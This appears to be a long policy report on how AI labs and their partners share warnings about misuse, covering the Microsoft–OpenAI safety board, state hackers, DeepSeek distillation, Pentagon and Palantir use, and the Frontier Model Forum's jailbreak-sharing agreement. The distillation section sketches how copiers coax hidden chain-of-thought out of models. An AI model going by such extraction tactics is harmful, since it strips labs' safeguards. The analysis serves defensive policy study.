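This was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of releasing that model without a safety review and of falsely telling others that it did not need one. Molo asked an expert witness, Schizer, to assume that this was true, and Schizer said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct. His answer relied on that assumption, so it is not evidence that the accusation was true.

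Altman faced these accusations in court, where Musk's lawyers cited the testimony of Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, while cross-examining him about his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Axios also reports that Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Altman's testimony is relevant to the motives of Musk, who owns a competing AI company, but it does not show which models the safety board had reviewed.

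The judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misdescribed the board's approvals. But the trial put sworn testimony about a private safety process on the public record, which none of the companies' publications had done.

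### Why the approval right did not hold

An approval right can stop a party from acting only if that party still needs something it does not have. For example, if a start-up needs its investors' consent to borrow money, the bank will usually ask for proof of that consent. Microsoft needed nothing more from OpenAI before the test in India. It had the model, owned the computers and the search engine, and could choose the users, so the only obstacle was an agreement to ask first.

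OpenAI would have had difficulty enforcing the agreement afterwards, because a serious penalty, such as withdrawing the model from Bing, would have risked a fight with the company that supplied its computing power and much of its money. If Kokotajlo is right that the board did nothing, this may be why.

OpenAI could also bypass the board. If Murati's testimony is accurate, its chief executive could avoid a review by telling colleagues that the lawyers had said it was unnecessary. The people who wanted to release a model therefore seem to have been able to decide whether it needed approval. The capability thresholds should have determined that, but people outside the two companies have never seen them and so cannot check whether a model met them.

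A technical lock would be stronger than a promise; for instance, OpenAI could keep a new model on systems that Microsoft's product teams cannot use until both companies sign a release. That would be hard to build because Microsoft runs the data centres. A simpler rule would require either company to tell OpenAI's directors, and perhaps a regulator, within a day of any public use of an unapproved model. It would not have stopped the test in India, but it would have given the directors a chance to ask about the complaints before the wider launch in February.

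The approval right was still useful because it made Microsoft's test a breach rather than an ordinary business decision that nobody had to explain. OpenAI's staff could recognise the breach, former employees could describe it to journalists, and Toner had documents to ask for. These checks came late and depended on people willing to make trouble, but a partner with only a right to be briefed has no approval rule to point to.

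### Microsoft's rules in 2026

It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, sets out how the company decides whether a highly capable model is safe to deploy, but it mentions neither the board nor OpenAI. The partnership terms that Microsoft published in April 2026 do not mention the board either.

These omissions are weak evidence that the board has closed. The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself, so a joint process for OpenAI's models could continue without appearing in it. But in 2023 Microsoft described the board to a government as a central part of its safety work, and the framework would have been a natural place to explain how it and the board fit together.

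The framework is more detailed than anything the companies have published about the joint board. Microsoft first tests a model on general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, because strong results may be an early sign of dangerous abilities. It runs these tests during development and before deployment, and then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply, trying to draw out the most it can do, and rates it low, medium, high or critical for each type of risk. For example, a model gets a "high" rating for cyberattacks if it meaningfully helps an attacker of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks.

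| | Joint board, as Microsoft described it in 2023 | Microsoft's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that reach thresholds agreed with OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft's own most advanced models |
| Thresholds | Not published | Published for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy |
| Who decides | Not published | Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates |
| If the risk stays too high | Not stated | Microsoft pledges to pause development and deployment |
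| What the public learns | No commitment about individual reviews | The model's capabilities, limits, relevant test results and risk rating, with sensitive details left out |

Outsiders can hold Microsoft to this framework more easily than to the joint process, because they can compare a published rating with a published threshold. But no other company takes part in the decision. The executives who approve a model work for the company that wants to sell it, and the internal auditors and board of directors who oversee the process also work for or answer to Microsoft.

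The framework's checks on outside models apply to an OpenAI model only if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ calculations. Connecting a finished model to a search engine and adding instructions and filters normally uses far less than either limit. A test like the one in India would therefore probably not trigger these checks today, though Microsoft's broader AI programme also evaluates the models it deploys.

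OpenAI's releases now come under its own safety committee, so if the joint board no longer meets, each company approves its own launches.

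## What partners tell labs about misuse and military use

Once a model is on sale, a partner may know more than the lab about some of the people using it. A cloud company such as Microsoft watches network traffic and investigates attacks on its customers, which a lab doesn't see. The lab has records of what users do with its models, and it can close their accounts. Microsoft's warnings to OpenAI about hackers have worked fairly well, as far as the public can tell. Partners' record of warning labs is much worse when the user is one of their own customers, and in the two best-known cases that customer was the US military.

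### How a warning leads to a closed account

Microsoft said in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that it was tracking more than 300 hostile groups, including 160 that act for governments and 50 ransomware gangs. These groups use many identities and servers, which Microsoft's staff try to link together. OpenAI can't easily do this from its own records, because a request to translate a technical paper looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a military hacker. OpenAI may therefore need someone else to tell it who is behind an account.

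A warning from Microsoft to OpenAI goes roughly like this:

1. Microsoft finds signs that an attacker is using OpenAI's service, for instance while watching the attacker's servers or investigating a break-in.
2. It notifies OpenAI and hands over the relevant data.
3. OpenAI compares the data with its own records and closes any account that has broken its rules.
4. One or both companies publish what they found, if they choose to.

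In February 2024, a year before it signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, Microsoft promised to notify any AI provider whose service an attacker was using. It said it would share enough data for the provider to verify the finding independently and act under its own policies. This is more than OpenAI promised partners at its stakeholder meetings. But Microsoft set no deadline beyond "promptly", and it promised to inform the public only "as appropriate".

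Microsoft and OpenAI published their first joint findings on 14 February 2024. Microsoft had collected information from the servers of known attackers and shared it with OpenAI, which then closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to governments. Two of the groups were Chinese, and the others were Russian, North Korean and Iranian. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used its models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming. Some also drafted text they could use for phishing, or tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

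OpenAI concluded that its models gave attackers only limited help beyond what ordinary tools provide, and Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models it monitored. When one of the Chinese groups asked for help with potentially malicious code, the model refused.

These conclusions suited both companies, which were selling the models, and outsiders could not check the conclusions by inspecting the accounts. Neither company said how many accounts OpenAI had closed. They also didn't say when Microsoft had first warned OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers kept their access after Microsoft noticed them. The attackers could also have opened new accounts, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be able to stop every case of misuse. Still, the companies named the groups and described what each had been doing. Microsoft also sorted the methods into categories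 and was working with MITRE to add them to its widely used catalogues of attack techniques. Other defenders could use this information even if they doubted the companies' reassuring conclusions.

The reassurance hasn't lasted. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes attackers who used AI at every stage of a cyberattack, sometimes with the help of jailbreaks.

Microsoft's discovery of malware it called SesameOp is a clearer example of what a partner can add. In July 2025, its incident response team was investigating a break-in at an organisation where intruders had been present for months, apparently to spy. The team found a backdoor, a hidden program that lets attackers keep control of a computer. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), the attackers used an OpenAI service for developers to leave commands for the malware to collect.

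Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. OpenAI disabled an account that it believed the attackers had used, along with the key that gave the malware access to it. OpenAI also confirmed that the account had made only limited use of the developer service and had not interacted with any of its models, so monitoring for dangerous chatbot questions would probably have found nothing. Microsoft had the malware but needed OpenAI to close the account, which OpenAI had little reason to suspect on its own.

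Microsoft published its analysis on 3 November 2025, with advice for other organisations on finding and blocking the malware. It did not say when in the preceding four months it had told OpenAI. The case is closer to ordinary computer security than to the dangers of powerful AI, since the attackers misused a normal feature of an online service and could presumably have used another company's service instead.

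### The warning about DeepSeek

Microsoft's best-known warning to OpenAI was about people taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models through its paid interface for software developers. Microsoft's security researchers saw this activity in autumn 2024 and believed the people might be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) attributes this account to unnamed people. Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

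OpenAI suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it learns similar abilities. The technique is common, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using it to build a competing product. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated and then blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*, which summarises reports by Bloomberg and the Financial Times.

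OpenAI confirmed part of this to Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, saying that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had revoked access for the accounts involved. It would not give details of its evidence about DeepSeek. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that the two companies cooperated against distillation, but the link to DeepSeek rests on their suspicions, and both compete with DeepSeek.

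In a February 2026 memo to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI said that distillation had continued after Microsoft's warning and become more sophisticated. Bloomberg reviewed the memo in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through other companies' services to hide where the requests came from. Closing accounts is less effective when people can easily regain access.

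It's debatable how much of this is about safety. OpenAI reasonably argued in the memo that a copied model often loses the original's safeguards, which makes it easier to misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry. But DeepSeek also gives away what OpenAI charges a subscription for, so OpenAI and its largest investor would have wanted to stop the copying even if it were harmless. The public heard about the warning only months later, through anonymous sources, after DeepSeek's new model had helped reduce the value of technology shares by almost $1 trillion.

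### The Pentagon's tests through Microsoft

In 2023 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. WIRED reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had nevertheless experimented with the models in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* notes that WIRED relied on unnamed sources.

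OpenAI employees discovered the Pentagon's experiments in 2023 and saw Pentagon officials walking through the company's San Francisco offices that year, according to Mint's *Pentagon quietly began testing OpenAI models in 2023 despite military ban*, another summary of WIRED's findings. The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure* adds that people inside OpenAI were confused about whether its military ban covered customers who came through Microsoft.

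Frank Shaw, the Microsoft spokesman who had earlier denied that the company tested GPT-4 in India, said the Azure service became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's terms. He did not say whether the Pentagon had used it. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told WIRED that the company wanted "a seat at the table" on national security and had been open with its employees. Neither statement denies the tests, which makes WIRED's account more credible, but the number of tests and their purpose remain unknown.

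The tests may not have broken any agreement. Microsoft had a broad licence to sell OpenAI's technology, and if its own terms allowed military use, the Pentagon was probably entitled to try the models. In that case, OpenAI's ban was much weaker than it looked to someone reading the policy in 2023, because armed forces could buy access to the models from OpenAI's biggest partner.

It's also unclear whether Microsoft told anyone at OpenAI. The employees seem to have found out for themselves, but the visits suggest that some of OpenAI's managers were already talking to the Pentagon. If Microsoft told no one, OpenAI could not enforce its own policy. If OpenAI's leaders did know, they didn't tell the staff or the public that the policy didn't describe what was happening.

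Microsoft's 2024 promise to notify other AI providers would not have covered this, because it applies to government hackers, organised manipulation campaigns and criminals. The Pentagon has been a Microsoft customer for decades.

OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. Two critics pointed out to The Intercept (2024) that Microsoft was a major defence contractor and resold OpenAI's software. Some OpenAI employees reportedly learned of the change from the press.

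Sales through partners remained hard to track after the ban ended. That August, Microsoft and Palantir, a software company that works for the US military, joined with defence and intelligence agencies to offer AI services, including GPT-4, on classified systems. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) warned that public contract records might not reveal OpenAI's work, because they could list another firm as the main contractor.

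OpenAI now sells to the Pentagon directly. It announced a pilot worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and an agreement to put its models on classified systems in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry* (2026), OpenAI says that under the second deal it keeps full control of its safety systems and involves its own security-cleared staff. It should therefore learn more about military use than it could through Microsoft. But Altman reportedly told employees that OpenAI does not get to decide how the Pentagon uses its tools. For unclassified work, the Pentagon has since introduced a version of ChatGPT that keeps data within the Pentagon's own environment, Fortune (2026) reports. This protects sensitive information, though it may limit OpenAI's ability to see misuse.

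Direct contracts don't necessarily give the public more information. The Intercept (2026) had to sue for the Pentagon's contract papers and received a heavily redacted document. In it, the military asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely decline a request. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement doesn't contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. Readers can't verify OpenAI's account without the signed contract.

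### Anthropic's conversation with Palantir

Anthropic also reached the military through partners, offering its model, Claude, for classified work on Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's AI platform. On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, killing scores of his guards and Venezuelan service members. A person familiar with the raid told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the preparations had involved Palantir's technology and Claude.

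Soon afterwards, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive during one of the companies' regular check-ins, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved of how the military had used its technology. He was alarmed and told the Pentagon.

Pentagon and administration officials, speaking anonymously, said Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the Maduro raid. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), one said the question suggested that the company "might not approve if it was". Another, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), said an Anthropic executive had contacted Palantir to ask. An official from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for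 the Defense Department, told Fox News that the way Anthropic raised the question had alarmed the Palantir executive.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Department of War. The spokesperson said it also had not discussed this with partners, or expressed concerns to them, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated the denial to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, when they met in late February. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had not even raised the topic with Palantir beyond standard operating conversations.

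Palantir's version has reached the public second-hand, through officials and Semafor's reporting, so it is difficult to separate what the Anthropic official said from what the Palantir executive inferred.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone could have asked a routine technical question about whether Claude had been running during the raid, and the listener could have taken it as an accusation. Anthropic's denial makes an exception for technical discussions, and the officials complain mainly about a question and what it implied. It is still unclear whether Anthropic asked about the raid at all, whether it did so at a scheduled meeting or made a special approach, and whether it objected. Everyone involved also had a motive to slant their account. Pentagon officials were in a contract dispute with Anthropic, Anthropic had a $200 million contract to protect, and Palantir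 needed to keep the Pentagon's confidence.

The conversation probably worsened an existing dispute. Administration officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that relations soured after Anthropic's response to the raid. But Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* had described an argument over contract terms before the Palantir exchange became public. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A tense exchange about missile attacks also worsened the dispute, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

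Hegseth brought up the Palantir conversation himself when he met Amodei, and said he would not let a company object to individual uses of its product. Negotiations collapsed on 27 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic said the department had no authority to do this and that it would go to court. Microsoft said it would continue to offer Claude to its own customers.

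Pentagon officials reasonably worried that Claude might unexpectedly block some military uses. A commander can't plan around software that might stop working because its maker dislikes the mission. But asking about a raid afterward doesn't interfere with it. Anthropic's leaders worried that the military might use Claude where it was unreliable, and they could only find out whether this had happened by asking someone.

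### Why hackers are easier to discuss than customers

Microsoft loses almost nothing when OpenAI closes a hacker's account. Microsoft's customers are safer, and both companies can publish the result as evidence that they take security seriously. But if Microsoft had told OpenAI about the Pentagon's tests in 2023, OpenAI might have objected to Microsoft's sale. Palantir had even more to lose, because the Pentagon might have blamed it for bringing in a supplier that seemed likely to object.

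Reasons other than money could also explain this. The details of a military raid are classified, so a Palantir executive might have been forbidden to share them with Anthropic. He may also have seen telling the Pentagon about a supplier's apparent doubts as an ordinary duty to a client.

The lab's options also differ when the user is a partner's customer. OpenAI was able to close the hackers' accounts because they were held with OpenAI, but a Microsoft customer has a contract with Microsoft. A lab that objects to how such a customer uses its model would have to persuade the partner to act or try to enforce its licence. Anthropic could have threatened to withdraw Claude, at the risk of losing its largest military contract and its route into classified work.

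What happened to Anthropic could also discourage other labs from asking questions. Regular check-ins are useful because staff can raise a small doubt before it becomes a formal complaint. If a question can be reported to the customer as a sign of disloyalty, staff will sensibly ask fewer, and the lab will know less about how its model performs in settings where mistakes can kill people.

A contract could reduce this risk by listing which uses a partner must report, how soon, and to whom at the lab. It could also state that asking about a use is not an objection to it. For classified work, the partner could report to lab employees with security clearances. Palantir would still have cared about losing the Pentagon's business, but its executive would have had a rule to follow instead of having to guess what Anthropic meant.

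In early March 2026, OpenAI said the Pentagon would convene a working group of leaders from AI labs, cloud companies and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. The labs could then question the military directly instead of going through a partner. But OpenAI described the group only as a forum for dialogue, with no requirement that the military report how it uses a model. The labs would also be raising their doubts with a customer that had just cut off one of their competitors.

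## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Microsoft has a financial reason to warn OpenAI about hackers, because it owns part of the company. Rival labs have less reason to help each other, although a jailbreak that works on one lab's model may well work on another's. In March 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, some of which are partners as well as rivals, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about such threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The Forum says the agreement has made its members' models safer, which is plausible, but the Forum has published very little that would let an outsider confirm it.

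### What the six companies agreed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its mandate was to set up trusted ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and other interested groups. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the year before the signing working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed.

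The Forum also tried out briefings based on members' publications. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people who misused its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. In its updates on the agreement, the Forum names the company that supplied information only for these exchanges.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, some of which are much easier for a recipient to check than others. If Anthropic passes on a jailbreak, Google's engineers can try it on their own model the same day. Data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data, also counts as a vulnerability but would take longer to confirm. A company can use information about threats, such as an attacker's methods or the technical traces of an attack, to search its own records for the same people.

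A warning about capabilities is harder to check. If OpenAI reported that a model still in development could help design a biological weapon, the other five companies couldn't test that model, but they would learn how far OpenAI had got. The information that is hardest for rivals to verify may therefore also be the most damaging for a company to share.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in its May 2026 brief:

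| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems for spotting attackers and build profiles of them |
| Safe development of models | Train a model to close known safety gaps, for instance with computer-generated examples |
| Incident response | Plan countermeasures to particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design tests that look for safety and security risks |
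| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study how to develop models responsibly and test them independently |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Look for unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

The list rules out using a rival's warning to build a more capable product or to win over the rival's customers. This would be difficult to enforce. For example, a warning might reveal that a rival's model became much better at finding software flaws after a certain kind of training. The recipient may use that information to design a safety test, but its researchers will still know it when they plan their next model. The Forum's brief doesn't explain how anyone would detect whether they used it to make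 that model more capable.

Members exchange the information in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that the Forum's legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law. It describes the arrangements only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell, for instance, how long a member may wait before sharing a finding.

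A member can respond to a warning by fixing its own model, but nothing in the agreement's published scope lets it delay a rival's release. This makes the agreement weaker than Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board was on paper. But Anthropic can use the agreement to warn Meta, which has no stake in Anthropic and no board seat through which to request a warning.

### The results the Forum claims

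In its February 2026 update, the Forum reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said the exchanges had supported members' efforts to make their models safer and more secure.

The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on "dual-use prompts", requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus spreads might come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack, and a lab has to decide how its model should answer. The resources cover biology and cyberattacks, and include test datasets and documents on good practice for models' answers.

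In February, the Frontier Model Forum said only that the shared information supported member firms' efforts to improve. By May, it was calling the first year's results "promising" and saying that shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no new evidence for this stronger claim.

The Forum's executive director testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) listed the sharing mechanism among the Forum's achievements, referred readers to the February update for details, and reported no further results.

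None of these documents gives the number of jailbreaks members exchanged or fixes that followed. They don't name a model that became safer or an attack that a warning prevented, and they cite no outside check. All the evidence of success therefore comes from an organisation that depends on the companies whose work it describes.

It is still plausible that members fixed flaws because of the agreement, since six companies with large security teams are unlikely to exchange jailbreaks and fix nothing. It is harder to know how much difference the agreement made, because staff at these labs also read each other's publications and might have found the same flaws themselves a few weeks later. It would be useful to compare how long members took to block shared jailbreaks with how long they took to block similar ones that nobody had shared.

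In February the Forum said it hoped to share more about the dual-use resources later in the year, and in May it promised further updates on information sharing "over the coming months". Neither the resources nor the updates appeared in the copy of the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list from 10 September 2026. Since the June testimony the list had gained two briefs, one on testing models for dangerous abilities in several languages and one on AI agents that use biological tools. Members' shared findings may have contributed to these briefs, but this isn't clear from their titles. The Forum may have decided to keep the dual-use resources private, since it said in February that some of its tools were too sensitive to release.

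### When it pays to withhold a finding

Each member would like to receive the others' findings without sharing its own. An example with invented numbers shows when an agreement like this can get members to share anyway.

In each round, each of six firms makes one finding. A firm that shares its finding loses 2 in staff time and advantage, and each of the other five gains 1. If all six share, each firm gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3 a round.

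A firm that withholds its finding doesn't pay the 2, so it gains 5. Suppose the others notice and exclude it, and it gains nothing in any later round. Whether withholding was worth it then depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Let *d* be the value it puts on a gain in the next round, as a share of the same gain now. Sharing in every round is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)

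and withholding is worth 5. Sharing is at least as good if 3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5, which works out as *d* ≥ 0.4. In other words, the firm should share if it values next round's gains at 40% or more of this round's. If the rounds are a few months apart, most companies probably care about the future at least that much.

This only works if the others can detect withholding. If they can't, the firm gains 5 in every round by withholding instead of 3 by sharing, so withholding is better however much the firm cares about the future. The other five can make the same calculation. If all six withhold, no firm shares or receives information, and each gains 0 a round instead of 3.

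In practice the others might notice some of the time. If *p* is the chance that they detect withholding in any given round, sharing pays if *d* ≥ 2 / (2 + 3*p*):

| Chance that the others notice | How much a firm must value next round's gains |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% of this round's |
| 50% | 57% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 0% | Sharing never pays |

Members of the Forum would probably find it hard to notice a company withholding information, because one that found five jailbreaks and shared three looks the same as one that found only three. The others might catch it if it later published the missing two, or if they discovered the same flaws and saw that its model already blocked them. Even then, they might not want to exclude it, because exclusion would lower each other member's payoff by 1 per round if the company would otherwise have resumed sharing. The Forum's updates mention no penalty for withholding.

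Firms have less reason to share warnings about capabilities than to share jailbreaks. Suppose a firm loses 4 instead of 2 by sharing a finding, because the finding reveals how good its next model is. It then gains only 1 a round when everyone shares. For sharing to remain worthwhile, it has to value next round's gains at least 80% as much as this round's, even if the others always notice when it withholds something. This suggests that firms will share more jailbreaks than capability warnings under the agreement. The February update fits this prediction, since it mentioned jailbreak collections but gave no example of a capability warning, though the Forum may have thought such warnings too sensitive to mention.

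The example leaves out an important reason to share. A disaster caused by one lab's model could bring strict regulation for all labs, so a lab benefits when its rivals fix their models. If each rival's fix were worth more than 0.4 to the lab that supplied the finding, the five fixes together would be worth more than the 2 it loses by sharing. The lab would then share even if nobody could detect withholding.

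### Warnings about model copying

The best-documented exchanges through the Forum are about distillation, which Microsoft had warned OpenAI about in 2024. An April 2026 Bloomberg report, carried by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, said the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that trained on their models' outputs without permission. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, though OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

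*The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, describes this as a plan that the three firms announced and that includes reporting Chinese efforts publicly. This seems to overstate what the firms had said. The Bloomberg report mentions no plan to publish anything, and only OpenAI had confirmed the sharing. Bloomberg also doesn't specify whether the exchanges came under the 2025 agreement, though the agreement's "threats" category, which covers unauthorised access to models, seems to fit.

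A lab working alone may find distillation hard to recognise. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, explains that copiers often want a model's chain of thought, which labs usually hide from users. They might ask the model to show its reasoning on a difficult science problem, to criticise and improve reasoning they supply, or to grade another model's answer and explain the grade in detail. A student or an honest software developer could make any of these requests. A lab that sees thousands of them from one group of accounts may still be unsure, but it can be more confident if two rivals have seen the same pattern.

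Like OpenAI, the Forum argues that a copy can lack the original's safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can run it on their own computers, where no lab can monitor them or cut off their access. Meserole went further in his testimony, arguing that any effort to secure critical US infrastructure will be ineffective without a parallel effort against distillation.

That claim is too strong for the evidence. In April the three labs had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation. In July Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* made the same point about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, while accepting national security as a good reason to act. Meserole's own testimony also describes hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea using advanced AI agents in their attacks, and stopping all distillation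 wouldn't take existing models away from them.

The labs also have a lot of money at stake. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the labs billions of dollars a year in profit, one person told Bloomberg. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the sharing as a way to protect their commercial edge from cheaper Chinese rivals. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on US labs' work, which is mainly a complaint about unfair competition.

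The sharing probably served both safety and commercial aims, since closing the account of someone copying a model makes an unsafe copy less likely and also holds back a cheap competitor. The agreement's limits on use don't separate these aims, because detecting unauthorised access, which can serve either, is one of the nine permitted purposes.

Knowing which copiers the labs pursue first would help show whether they care more about safety or revenue. A lab that cared mainly about safety would start with people collecting answers about biology or hacking, wherever they were, while one focused on revenue would start with whoever was taking the most data and selling the result at the lowest price. The public record fits the revenue motive somewhat better. Anthropic has named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all commercial competitors, and the labs cite the volume of large-scale requests as a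 measure of the problem. But a company that copies a model's general abilities may also pick up dangerous ones, so the labs could have a safety reason to go after the largest copiers.

Copying has continued since April. In September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, November 2026). Companies can also buy other people's conversations with a model instead of questioning it themselves, so the buyer may not have an account for the lab to close. Martindale (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026) considers this harder to stop than direct copying.

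The sharing may still have reduced copying, but the labs can't rely on comparing suspicious accounts to stop it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models, so any safeguards lost in copying could be missing from American products too.

### Antitrust limits on sharing

Competing companies can violate US antitrust law by exchanging information in order to fix prices or by agreeing to refuse the same customer. Sharing a list of suspected copiers could come close to an agreement to refuse customers if each lab closed accounts only because another lab suspected them.

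According to the April report in the Hindustan Times, uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what the labs shared about distillation. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to government agencies might become public.

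These are reasonable requests, but antitrust law explains silence on some subjects better than on others. A jailbreak has little to do with prices or customers, so Meta could presumably tell Google about one without much legal risk. Whether they can share information about distillation is less certain, because it closely involves the companies' commercial interests.

A broad exemption could allow six of the largest companies in AI to discuss which competitors to shut out. A narrower rule might let them exchange technical signs of copying, as long as each company decided separately whether to close an account and kept records for the authorities to inspect. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre partly to deal with distillation, and such a centre could operate under a narrower rule.

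### The case for secrecy and a narrow scope

The Forum argues that companies share more useful information when the scope is narrow. In its May brief, it warns that a vague mandate can overwhelm people with messages that lack context, while important warnings are missed because nobody is assigned to receive them. By limiting the scope to a few well-defined risks, the Forum can put the teams working on the same problem in direct contact. Meserole similarly advised Congress to focus on "signal rather than volume".

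There is also a strong case for keeping the contents secret. Anyone could use a published collection of jailbreaks before the labs had blocked them, and companies would admit to fewer weaknesses if outsiders could read about them.

The Forum could report results without revealing what members shared. It could publish how many findings members shared in each category, how quickly they shared them, and how often a recipient changed something. Counts alone could mislead, because a company might pad its total with trivial jailbreaks. An outside evaluator, such as a government AI institute, could provide better evidence by testing a random sample of shared jailbreaks on all six companies' models, first on the day of the warning and again a month later. The evaluator could do the same with jailbreaks that nobody had shared and publish only the success rates, from which attackers would learn almost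 nothing. If the shared jailbreaks stopped working much sooner, that would be good evidence that the agreement helps.

Publishing each company's count might also encourage members to share more. A company that released several powerful models over two years but reported no capability warnings would face questions about why.

### Plans to include other companies and governments

The Forum wants to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. In the invented example, a larger group makes sharing more attractive. With eleven firms, each shared finding helps ten others, and a firm that expects the others to notice if it withholds findings should share even if it values next round's gains only 20% as much as this round's. In practice, a larger group would also make leaks more likely, which would make sharing riskier.

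From the start, the Forum's mandate included sharing information with governments, but in May 2026 it was still only exploring how to do so. Meserole told Congress that many labs already had their own voluntary channels to the US government, and that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He also said that policymakers had known relatively little about how quickly AI's hacking abilities were improving. Some of these channels already existed at the time, which is a reason to doubt that the labs' voluntary briefings are enough.

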